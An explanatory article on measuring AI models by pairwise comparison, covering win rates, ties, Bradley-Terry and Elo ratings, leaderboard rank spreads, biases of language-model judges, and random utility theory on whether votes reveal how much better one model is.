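# Measuring how much better one AI model is, not only which one wins

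## What a win rate records and what it leaves out

Pairwise comparison evaluates AI models by having two of them answer the same prompt and asking a judge which answer is better. The judge may be a person or another language model. Each verdict is a win for one side or a tie, sometimes with a grade such as "much better". Evaluators usually summarize the verdicts from many prompts as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins.

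Ties need a rule, and a common one gives each side half a win. The formula in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) is typical:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

If each tie counts as half a win, a model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60%. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, shows both a win-rate figure and a wins-plus-ties figure. For the same model, outright wins alone would come to 50% and wins plus ties to 70%. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play pairs of AI-built browser games, a vote that both games are bad also counts as half a win for each model, so two broken games can affect the win rate in the same way as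 two excellent ones.

### Why evaluators compare answers in pairs

Many benchmarks ask questions with known answers that a program can check, but a request for a travel blog post has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of language models as judges, argued that a rule-based program for grading such replies would be extremely hard to write. It also pointed out that exam-style benchmarks could not distinguish a chatbot trained on human preferences from its base model, although users strongly preferred the trained one.

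The public voting site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asks users to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Picking between two answers doesn't require such a standard. This approach has a long history in psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and judgments. According to *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), annotators agree more on pairs than on absolute scores.

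Language-model judges also benefit from comparing answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about twenty distinct scores. When it saw both answers together and could choose either one or a tie, it declared a tie in 3.9% of cases. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time.

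Preferences between models also hold steady while standards for an acceptable answer change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that period. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. "Better than the other one" therefore means much the same a year later, but "acceptable" does not. A win rate also hides how often voters rejected both answers, which was about 17% of the time, because it either counts those votes as ties or discards them.

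Evaluators use the method in two main settings, one of which is the public arena. On Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models were anonymous count towards the rankings.

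The other setting is a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. Zheng and colleagues supported this approach by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81%. Language-model judges often favoured whichever answer came first, so the team ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. Evaluators now use more judges. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, describes how its own version of GDPval draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three models from different laboratories.

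The original *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two settings because it used a fixed set of tasks but had human professionals judge the work. An expert in the relevant occupation ranked a model's work and a human professional's work, both unlabeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

### Three meanings of "how much better"

A reader who learns that one model beats another 60% of the time will probably want to know how much better it is. That could mean how often it wins, by how much, or how certain the result is, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

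A win rate measures only how often a model wins. Arena describes its leaderboards in its help pages as ranking models "by how often they are preferred". The ratings on such leaderboards use a different scale, but they also come from counts of wins.

Margin is how much better one answer is than the other in a single comparison, on a stated scale such as points from a grader, checklist items passed or minutes of repair work saved. A win rate doesn't record margins, because a slightly better answer and a much better one each add one win.

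Certainty is how sure an evaluator can be of the measured frequency or margin of wins, given a limited number of prompts and a judge that makes mistakes. For win rates, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. With 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. With 600 wins in 1,000, it runs from 56.9% to 63.0%. The larger sample makes the estimate more certain but doesn't mean the model is better. Arena expresses certainty as a "rank spread", the best and worst positions a model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the models.

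Intervals of this kind account only for random sampling error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how a judge's mistakes bias the share it reports. They consider a judge that marks single answers correct or incorrect. If it passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the right ones, the share it reports as correct will on average be too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%, however many answers it marks. Their formulas are for single answers, but a judge's mistakes can also bias its verdicts on pairs, so a narrow interval around those verdicts can be in the wrong place.

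The most common mistake is to treat strong evidence that a model is better as evidence that it is much better. If a model wins 5,200 of 10,000 comparisons, the confidence interval excludes 50%, the evaluator calls the model "significantly better", and readers picture a large gap. Treating a high win rate as a large gap in quality is a more understandable mistake, because the two often rise together. In Landesberg's experiment, the judge picked the right answer 66.3% of the time when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% of the time when it was large. With a judge like that, a model whose answers are better by a wider margin will also win more often.

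That link helps explain why win counts can put models in a sensible order without showing how far apart they are. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, took five benchmarks with known answers, hid the answers from a judge and ranked the models by pairwise comparison alone. On four of the five, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in a different order than in the ranking by accuracy. The ratings also tracked accuracy fairly closely, but they did not recover the actual accuracy figures.

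### A model that wins more often and scores lower

An invented example shows the difference between how often a model wins and by how much. Models A and B answer the same 100 prompts, and a grader scores each answer on a 10-point scale.

| Prompts | Better answer | Margin on each prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | 1 point | 60 points to A |
| 40 | B | 4 points | 160 points to B |

Suppose models A and B are scored on the same 100 prompts. A scores 7 to B's 6 on 60 of them, and 4 to B's 8 on the other 40. A's win rate is 60%, but its average score is 5.8, a full point below B's 6.8, because A wins by 1 point and loses by 4.

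Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The win rate is the chance that A has the better answer to a prompt picked at random from the set. The average is the number of points per prompt a user would gain or lose by choosing A over B. A person with one question who only wants the best odds of getting the better answer should pick A. A firm that depends on the combined quality of all hundred answers should pick B, as long as the points mean what they appear to mean.

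The interval for A's win rate lies just above 50%, and the usual 95% interval for A's deficit in average score runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. An evaluator could reasonably be confident both that A wins more than half the time and that it scores lower on average, so more data would not resolve the disagreement between the two measures.

The same win rate is compatible with a wide range of average score differences. If scores run from 1 to 10 in whole points and there are no ties, a model that wins 60% of comparisons could trail by 3.0 points on average, if it wins by 1 point and loses by 9. It could also lead by 5.0 points on average, if it wins by 9 and loses by 1.

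A defender of the win rate can fairly object that the average takes the scale too literally, since the step from 4 to 8 may not be worth four times the step from 6 to 7. But in the example, B stays ahead as long as each of its 40 wins is worth more than 1.5 times each of A's 60. Counting wins also involves a value judgment, because it gives every win the same weight. There is a formal case for equal weights, which deserves separate treatment.

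*TrustJudge* (2025) documents a similar pattern in real language-model judges, which sometimes give one side the lower score and then prefer it in a direct comparison. A judge that does this on a single pair of answers contradicts itself, but the same pattern between two models over many prompts is not necessarily a contradiction, as the grader in the example shows.

GDPval's win rate counts every loss equally but, unusually, the paper also reports how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a human professional's. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work but the human's was stronger. Roughly 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, a class that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another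 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

### Where information about size goes missing

An evaluation produces a published number in three stages: a judge gives verdicts, an evaluator aggregates them, and someone writes the report. Any of these stages can lose information about how much better one model is.

If the judge can only choose A, B or a tie, the verdict doesn't record how much better the winner was. Recovering that margin later means going back to the answers, as Patwardhan and colleagues did. Comparisons can also allow finer choices. Chiang and colleagues noted that their statistical framework would accept votes expressing different degrees of preference, though they worked mainly with the two-way case. An arena tool from NVIDIA gives annotators five grades, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B", plus a button for when both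 outputs are bad.

Even when evaluators have measured the margin of each win, they can discard it when they combine results into a ranking. NVIDIA's dashboard ranks models by an Elo rating and lists their wins, losses and ties, with no separate count for "strong" wins. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares forecasting systems, has a numerical error for every forecast, but its head-to-head comparison keeps only which system's error was lower, scoring 1 for a win, one-half for a tie and 0 for a loss. Two errors count as tied only if they match to within about one part in ten billion, so practically any difference makes a full win. This is reasonable because the benchmark mixes multiple-choice and numeric questions, whose errors lie on different scales, and wins can be counted the same way for both. Artificial Analysis does something similar in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office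 projects. It converts pass-or-fail results on a detailed checklist into synthetic head-to-head matches so that they can be combined with the other ratings. The gap between two models' checklist results then affects the final number only through how often one of them comes out ahead.

Even a careful aggregate score can be published without its context. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents by human preference, keeps much of that context by reporting each agent's rating with its number of comparisons, wins and raw win rate, along with 95% intervals from 500 resamplings of the data. Readers can tell from these figures how often an agent wins and how certain the results are, but not how large its wins are. *GDPval* puts the severity grades for GPT-5's losses in an appendix. Its main text reports that experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time,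 as good as or better than the human's.

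## How Bradley-Terry and Elo turn wins into a strength

A win rate depends on the opponents. Winning 60% of comparisons against strong opponents means more than winning 60% against weak ones, and models on a public leaderboard rarely face the same mix. Leaderboards therefore tend to publish a rating that accounts for the opponents. Arena and many others calculate it with the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952.

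### From a win probability to a strength

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor $i$ a positive number $\gamma_i$. It assumes that a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

If model A has the number 3 and model B has the number 2, A should win 60% of the time. The odds on A are the chance that it wins divided by the chance that it loses, which is 3 to 2, or $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$ in general. Taking the natural logarithm turns this ratio into a difference. With $u_i = \ln \gamma_i$,

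$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = u_i - u_j, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

The number $u_i$ is the Bradley-Terry strength of model $i$, and the difference $u_i - u_j$ is the log-odds that model $i$ beats model $j$.

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69.2% of the time. An evaluator can use this to predict the result for two models that have never been compared directly. This is a strong assumption, and real judges' choices don't always fit it.

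### Fitting the strengths to the votes

Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so the evaluator looks for the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the model's probability of that result, the quantity to maximize is

$$L(u) = \prod_{i<j} P_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}} \, (1 - P_{ij})^{\,w_{ji}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model is an ordinary logistic regression, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each comparison is one row of data, with +1 in one model's column, −1 in its opponent's and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the model marked +1 won and 0 if it lost, and the regression coefficients are the strengths. Chiang and colleagues fit Chatbot Arena's votes this way, by minimizing a penalty called cross-entropy. The penalty for a 70% prediction is 0.36 if it comes true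 and 1.20 if it doesn't.

With only two models, the fitted lead is just the win rate on another scale. A model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons gets a lead of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. With more models, the fitted strengths usually can't match every win rate exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. The results against B imply that A should beat C about 69% of the time, but A won only 60%. The best-fitting strengths predict 56.7% for A against B and for B against C, and 63.3% for A against C.

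None of these predictions matches the observed 60%, but they add up to each model's actual number of wins, which for A is 120 out of 200. A plain fit always reproduces these totals, so a strength describes how a model did against all its opponents combined and can be somewhat wrong about any one of them.

A model's estimated strength depends partly on which opponents it faced. Arena shows some pairs of models much more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. Weighting can't help if two groups of models have never been compared with each other, because no votes connect their scales.

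A regression can also include terms for things other than the models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives an example from May. Arena had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles and noticed two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias, so those advantages no longer count towards a model's strength.

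### Converting strengths to Elo points

A lead of 0.405 means little to most readers, so leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that chess players use. The United States Chess Federation adopted Elo ratings in 1960, and a lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of 10 to 1. The conversion is

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,u_i \approx 1000 + 173.7\,u_i, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

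The 1000 is a convention. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic" in a technical post on extending its ratings, since it doesn't change any prediction. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against a rival leads it by 70 points.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 1.19 to 1 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
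| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

When the lead is small, each Elo point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win probability, so seven points add about one percentage point. At large leads the curve flattens, so each point adds less.

### Online Elo depends on the order of the games

"Elo" is also the name of a way of calculating ratings, and people often use the word for both the scale and the method. In the original chess method, which statisticians call online, the ratings change after every game:

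$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is A's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and usually one-half for a draw), and $E_A$ is A's win probability predicted from the current ratings. The step size $K$ controls how far one game can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that chess conventionally uses a $K$ of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

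Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1500, the step size is 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, it rises to 1516 and B drops to 1484. B's win is then a mild upset and moves both ratings by 17.5 points, so B finishes 2.9 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes 2.9 points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same two games gives them equal strength in either order.

The two methods are closely related. In its post on extending the ratings, Arena describes Elo, the online version, as logistic regression that takes one small corrective step after each battle. Because the step size is constant, the ratings never settle, which is useful for rating a person whose skill changes. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, the computer scientist Roland Daynauth notes that chess games have a logical order because players develop over their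 careers, while an AI model stays the same between releases and can play many games at once. The order of its games depends mostly on when people happened to vote, and ideally it wouldn't affect the rating.

Boubdir and colleagues used simulated votes to measure how the order of results affects Elo ratings. They fixed the true chance that one model beats another, generated 1,000 results, and calculated the ratings after shuffling them. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When the chance was close to 50%, ratings from a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, and large step sizes made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orderings removed most of the instability.

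Even averaged ratings could put models in the wrong order. In one simulation with three models, A had a 51% chance of beating B, and B easily beat C. With a step size of 1, A finished 20 points below B after the team averaged the ratings over 100 orderings. With a step size of 16, A finished 7 points above B, about what a 51% win probability implies. Steps of 1 were probably too small to move the ratings far enough from their common starting point.

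Chatbot Arena originally published online Elo ratings and, according to Michigan Engineering, moved to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. Chiang and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation. Some benchmarks still report both. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) calculates Elo ratings and then adds a Bradley-Terry fit for more stable rankings, because the fit doesn't depend on the order of updates.

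### The Michigan comparison of rating systems

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested four rating systems in *Ranking Unraveled* (2024): Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method simulates walkers who move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a match, and ranks the models by how often the walkers visit them.

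The team used two sets of human votes. One had 244,978 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The other, called SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

In one test, the team took groups of three models in which A had won most of its comparisons with B, and B most of its comparisons with C, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each system to three-quarters of the votes and used it to predict how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win. They scored the predictions with F1, on which a perfect score is 1.

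| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the four systems predicted equally well, and all ranked the models much as a plain win rate would. The percentages for keeping the order were low there, perhaps because each pair of models had only about 52 comparisons. With so few, chance could easily determine which of two similar models won the majority.

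The systems differed more on the uneven Arena data. Bradley-Terry kept the most orderings but overestimated strong models with far more wins than losses. For GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, Bradley-Terry's F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo. Daynauth and colleagues tried weighting the regression, which made almost no difference.

Elo made the best predictions on the Arena data, but the team advises against it. Its accuracy varied widely with the step size, and the best value was below the customary 32. Its rankings also varied between runs, even when each run averaged 10,000 orderings of the same SLAM votes. Two such runs ranked the same two models differently. The team recommends Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for most others.

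Arena has a large, uneven set of votes and still uses Bradley-Terry, but it has changed the method since that study. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard from LMArena (Arena's name at the time), includes a reweighting feature for models with fewer battles.

### Reading a current leaderboard

On November 22, 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520. A 7-point lead means that voters should prefer Carbon about 51.0% of the time. Carbon led the tenth-placed model, Claude Opus 4.7 at its high reasoning setting, by 26 points, which means voters should prefer Carbon 53.7% of the time. Carbon should lose 45 of every 100 comparisons even with the fifteenth-placed model. Differences become obvious only much further down the leaderboard. Carbon should beat Granite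 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model with 1305 points, 78% of the time.

The top of the board was even closer in early September. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 (±4). If the 2-point gap was real, voters would prefer Fable 5 in about 503 of every 1,000 comparisons. An evaluator comparing the two models directly would need roughly 116,000 votes for the 95% interval on Fable 5's win rate to lie entirely above 50%. The 7-point gap in November would require about 9,500.

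Arena shows the uncertainty in each score with a 95% confidence interval, and since November 2025 it has also given each model a rank spread. LMArena defines the best rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

For example, in an undated table that Arena published at about the same time as the November leaderboard, the top model had 1526 points, give or take 10, so its interval ran from 1516 to 1536. Its best possible rank was 1, because no other model's interval lay wholly above that range. Its worst possible rank was 3, because two other models had upper limits above 1516, at 1527 and 1517.

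Before the change, Arena displayed only the best rank in each model's spread, which favoured models with few votes. In the same table, an OpenAI model and a Moonshot model both had 1485 points. The OpenAI model had 43,925 votes and a spread of 13 to 34. The Moonshot model had 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. Under the old rule, Arena would have listed the OpenAI model 13th and the Moonshot model 9th, only because the Moonshot model's rank was less certain with fewer votes.

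The rank spread can also make models look closer than they are. LMArena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap. The top model's spread of 1 to 3 overlaps with the fourth model's spread of 3 to 10, so they count as tied. Yet the fourth model's score interval, 1501 to 1513, doesn't overlap with the top model's. Looking at the scores and intervals as well as the spreads gives a better comparison of two particular models.

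### A lead in points is not a margin of quality

A lead in points represents only the win probability shown in the table. It measures how reliably a judge picks one model over another, which can be very different from how much better that model's answers are, so a 100-point lead isn't necessarily a large improvement or a 10-point lead a small one.

Suppose A's answer is only slightly better than B's on every prompt, and the judge never makes a mistake. A then wins every comparison. A larger estimated lead always fits these results better, so no finite lead fits best. Yamasaki (2026) notes in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that the strength of a player with only wins or only losses can become infinite.

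If this judge made one mistake in 100 comparisons, A's lead would be 798 points. If it made one in 1,000, the lead would be 1,200 points, even though the answers would be equally good in both cases. Software can keep the lead finite by penalizing large strengths, but the size of the lead then depends partly on the penalty.

A less accurate judge would shrink A's lead. If the judge recognised the better answer 85% of the time, A would lead by 301 points, and at 70% it would lead by 147. Points from leaderboards with different judges or prompts are therefore not comparable, even when the models are the same.

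A model can also have a higher Elo rating than another while giving worse answers on average. In the earlier invented example, A's 60% win rate puts it 70 Elo points ahead of B, although its average score was lower.

Points are still often informative about quality, because judges like Landesberg's make fewer mistakes when the gap between two answers is large. To also treat a lead in points as a measurement of that gap, we need assumptions about the judge's errors, which are the subject of random utility theory.

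The zero point has no meaning either. Fang and colleagues explain that win probabilities depend only on differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators have to set the zero point by some convention, such as making the strengths sum to zero. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero.

Such choices visibly affect Arena's scores. In LMArena's example for its open-source code, a fit to votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points. On the live leaderboard in November 2026, Granite 4.1 8B had 1305 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was far above it. The 1124 and 1305 came from separate fits with different votes and different models. Changing which votes count can also change the scores on a single leaderboard. In Arena's version without ties, the top two models had 1550 and 1547 points.

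For the same reason, the percentage difference between two ratings doesn't measure how much better one model is. A rating of 1530 is 2% higher than one of 1500, but if the evaluator had added 100 instead of 1000 to every strength, the same models would have had ratings of 630 and 600, a 5% difference with the same win probability.

### One scale for every opponent

427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and each pair could have its own win probability. Bradley-Terry describes all of these probabilities with 426 free numbers, one strength for each model except the one whose strength is fixed by convention. This requires assuming that each model has the same strength against every opponent.

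That assumption fails badly if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons, every model has 100 wins and 100 losses. The fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for each pair. All three predictions are wrong, and more votes wouldn't improve them. Chiang and colleagues use confidence intervals that remain valid when the Bradley-Terry model is imperfect, but those intervals apply to the best-fitting strengths and don't guarantee that the prediction for any particular pair is accurate.

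The shape of the curve that turns a lead into a win probability is also an assumption. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the bell curve instead of the logistic one, and Yamasaki proposes learning the shape from the data. The choice probably matters little for closely matched models, because the usual curves are very similar near 50%. It matters more for models hundreds of points apart. Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on similar models, so predictions for distant ones depend heavily on chains of comparisons through intermediate opponents.

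Language-model judges sometimes have circular preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied these on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, called the baseline. The study checked, prompt by prompt, whether a judge's preferences among three models were consistent. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, whichever models it compared. Both judges date from 2023, and the stronger one was much more consistent, so current judges probably do better.

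One cause of the inconsistent preferences was position bias, the sensitivity to answer order that Zheng and colleagues had also found. The team reduced it by averaging results from both orders. Inconsistent preferences remained even on prompts where order made no difference, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo applied different criteria to different pairs. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made inconsistent preferences more common.

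Most of the inconsistency averaged out over many prompts. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. But the win rates still differed from what Bradley-Terry predicts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have done the same. It won 72% of the time. In Elo points, that is a lead of 164 instead of 131, and the 33-point difference is larger than the 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena's November leaderboard.

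Discrepancies like this make a ranking depend on which model is the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of positions matched between two rankings.

To fix this, they drop the baseline, have every model play every other, and fit Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results. They used Chatbot Arena's ranking as the reference and adjusted both methods for the judge's preference for long answers. The tournament raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation, a stricter measure of agreement in order, from 82.1% to 86.3%. These gains are modest compared with the gain from adjusting AlpacaEval for length, which had raised its Spearman correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%.

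The tournament averages each model's results over many opponents, so no single unusual pairing decides its rank, but it doesn't make the judge any more consistent. It also requires many matches, because a new model has to play every model already on the list. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version with fewer matches, which works like a binary search and chooses each new opponent according to the results so far. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes about 5 opponents instead of 20, and its rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

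## Whether choices alone can reveal strength of preference

If a judge always picks the better answer, however small its advantage, the votes don't show how much better it is. But real judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair, more often when the two answers are close in quality. Psychologists and economists have long used this inconsistency to estimate how strongly people prefer one thing to another, and under one interpretation, the Bradley-Terry model does the same for AI models.

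### Random utility

In a random-utility model, how often A beats B carries information about how much better A is. Each option has a fixed value to the judge, called its utility, which the judge perceives with a random error. The judge chooses whichever option seems better at that moment. When A is only slightly better than B, the errors often reverse the order and the votes split, but as the gap grows, reversals become rare and A gets nearly all the votes.

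The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, and experiments support its main prediction. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews evidence that people pick the brighter light or the louder sound more reliably as the difference grows. The same pattern appears in matters of taste, such as favourite colours, and in choices between gambles.

Let $m$ be the difference between A's utility and B's, and let $s$ be the noise scale, a number for how large the errors tend to be. Fang and colleagues note that errors with a particular bell-like shape, the Gumbel distribution, lead exactly to the Bradley-Terry formula:

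$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/s}}, \qquad m = s \,\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{1 - P(\text{A wins})}$$

With a noise scale of 1, a margin of 1 point gives A 73.1% of the votes, 2 points give it 88.1% and 4 points give it 98.2%. The second equation converts the share of votes back to a margin, but only in multiples of $s$. A 73.1% share could mean a 1-point margin with a noise scale of 1, or a 2-point margin with a noise scale of 2. An evaluator who doesn't know $s$ can still say that one margin is twice another if the noise was the same in both comparisons.

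That condition is hard to meet. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly every judge would notice either improvement, so both would win almost 100% of the time, and the formula would treat them as about equally large. A lopsided vote shows that a difference is easy to see, often but not always because it is important.

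### The 60/40 example with noisy voters

Suppose the 100 rows in the earlier invented example are users instead of prompts, and all of them compare the same two answers. Sixty users prefer A by 1 point and forty prefer B by 4 points, so A's average margin is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1.0$.

If sixty of a hundred users prefer A and nobody makes errors, A wins 60% of the votes. It would also win 60% if the other forty users preferred B by 400 points.

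With logistic noise of scale 1, A's supporters vote for it 73.1% of the time and B's supporters vote for A only 1.8% of the time:

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.446$$

A's win rate falls to 44.6%, so B now wins. The errors brought the winner into line with the average margin because A's supporters, whose preferences were weaker, made many more of them than B's did. But the fitted gap is $\ln(0.446/0.554) = -0.22$, less than a quarter of the true average of −1.0. B leads by 38 Elo points, whereas a uniform 1-point preference for B would have given it a lead of 174.

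Even whether choices identify the right winner depends on how noisy the users are. The next table changes only the noise and keeps the users' margins the same. The last column assumes that the evaluator somehow knows the noise scale and uses it to convert the fitted gap into points.

| Noise scale | A's win rate | Fitted gap in points (true average −1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.9% | +0.06 |
| 1 | 44.6% | −0.22 |
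| 2 | 42.1% | −0.64 |
| 4 | 44.5% | −0.89 |
| 10 | 47.6% | −0.98 |

When the noise scale is below about 0.62, A wins most of the votes and the fit has the wrong sign, so more careful voters would make this particular estimate worse. Very noisy voters make it nearly right, but an evaluator would need more votes. At a noise scale of 10, it would take about 1,600 votes for the 95% interval to exclude 50%, compared with about 320 at a noise scale of 1.

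The table also shows why the evaluator can't work out the noise scale from the votes. Scales of 1 and 4 produce almost the same win rate, although the gaps in points differ by a factor of four.

### Why mixing users breaks the recovery

The formula recovers the margin if every user has the same one. If all 100 users preferred B by 1 point, A would win 26.9% of the votes at a noise scale of 1, and the formula would turn 26.9% back into a margin of −1.0. When users' margins differ, the evaluator sees only the average of their probabilities. The curve that turns margins into probabilities flattens at both ends, so applying the formula to the average probability doesn't give the average margin.

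B's supporters are already on the flat part of the curve, so if they preferred B by 40 points instead of 4, A's average margin would drop from −1.0 to −15.4, but its win rate would drop only from 44.6% to 43.9%.

In a simplified setting, with linear utilities and normally distributed differences between answers, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that a single fit to a mixed population recovers a weighted average of the users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of their votes. This variance is largest for users who are nearly indifferent, so the users with the strongest preferences have the least influence on the fitted gap. In the example, the variance is 0.197 for one of A's supporters, about eleven times as large as the 0.018 for one of B's.

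In the paper's own example, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 point, and the rest prefer the other by some larger amount. At a noise scale of 1, the first option wins at least 51.2% of the votes, however strongly the minority objects. Similarly, if ten users in the 60/40 example move from B's side to A's, A wins 51.7% of the votes but still trails by half a point on average.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the option with more votes also has the higher average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The standard economic models of varied tastes meet this condition because they use normal distributions. The 60/40 example doesn't, because A's supporters are 2 points above the average margin and B's are 3 points below it.

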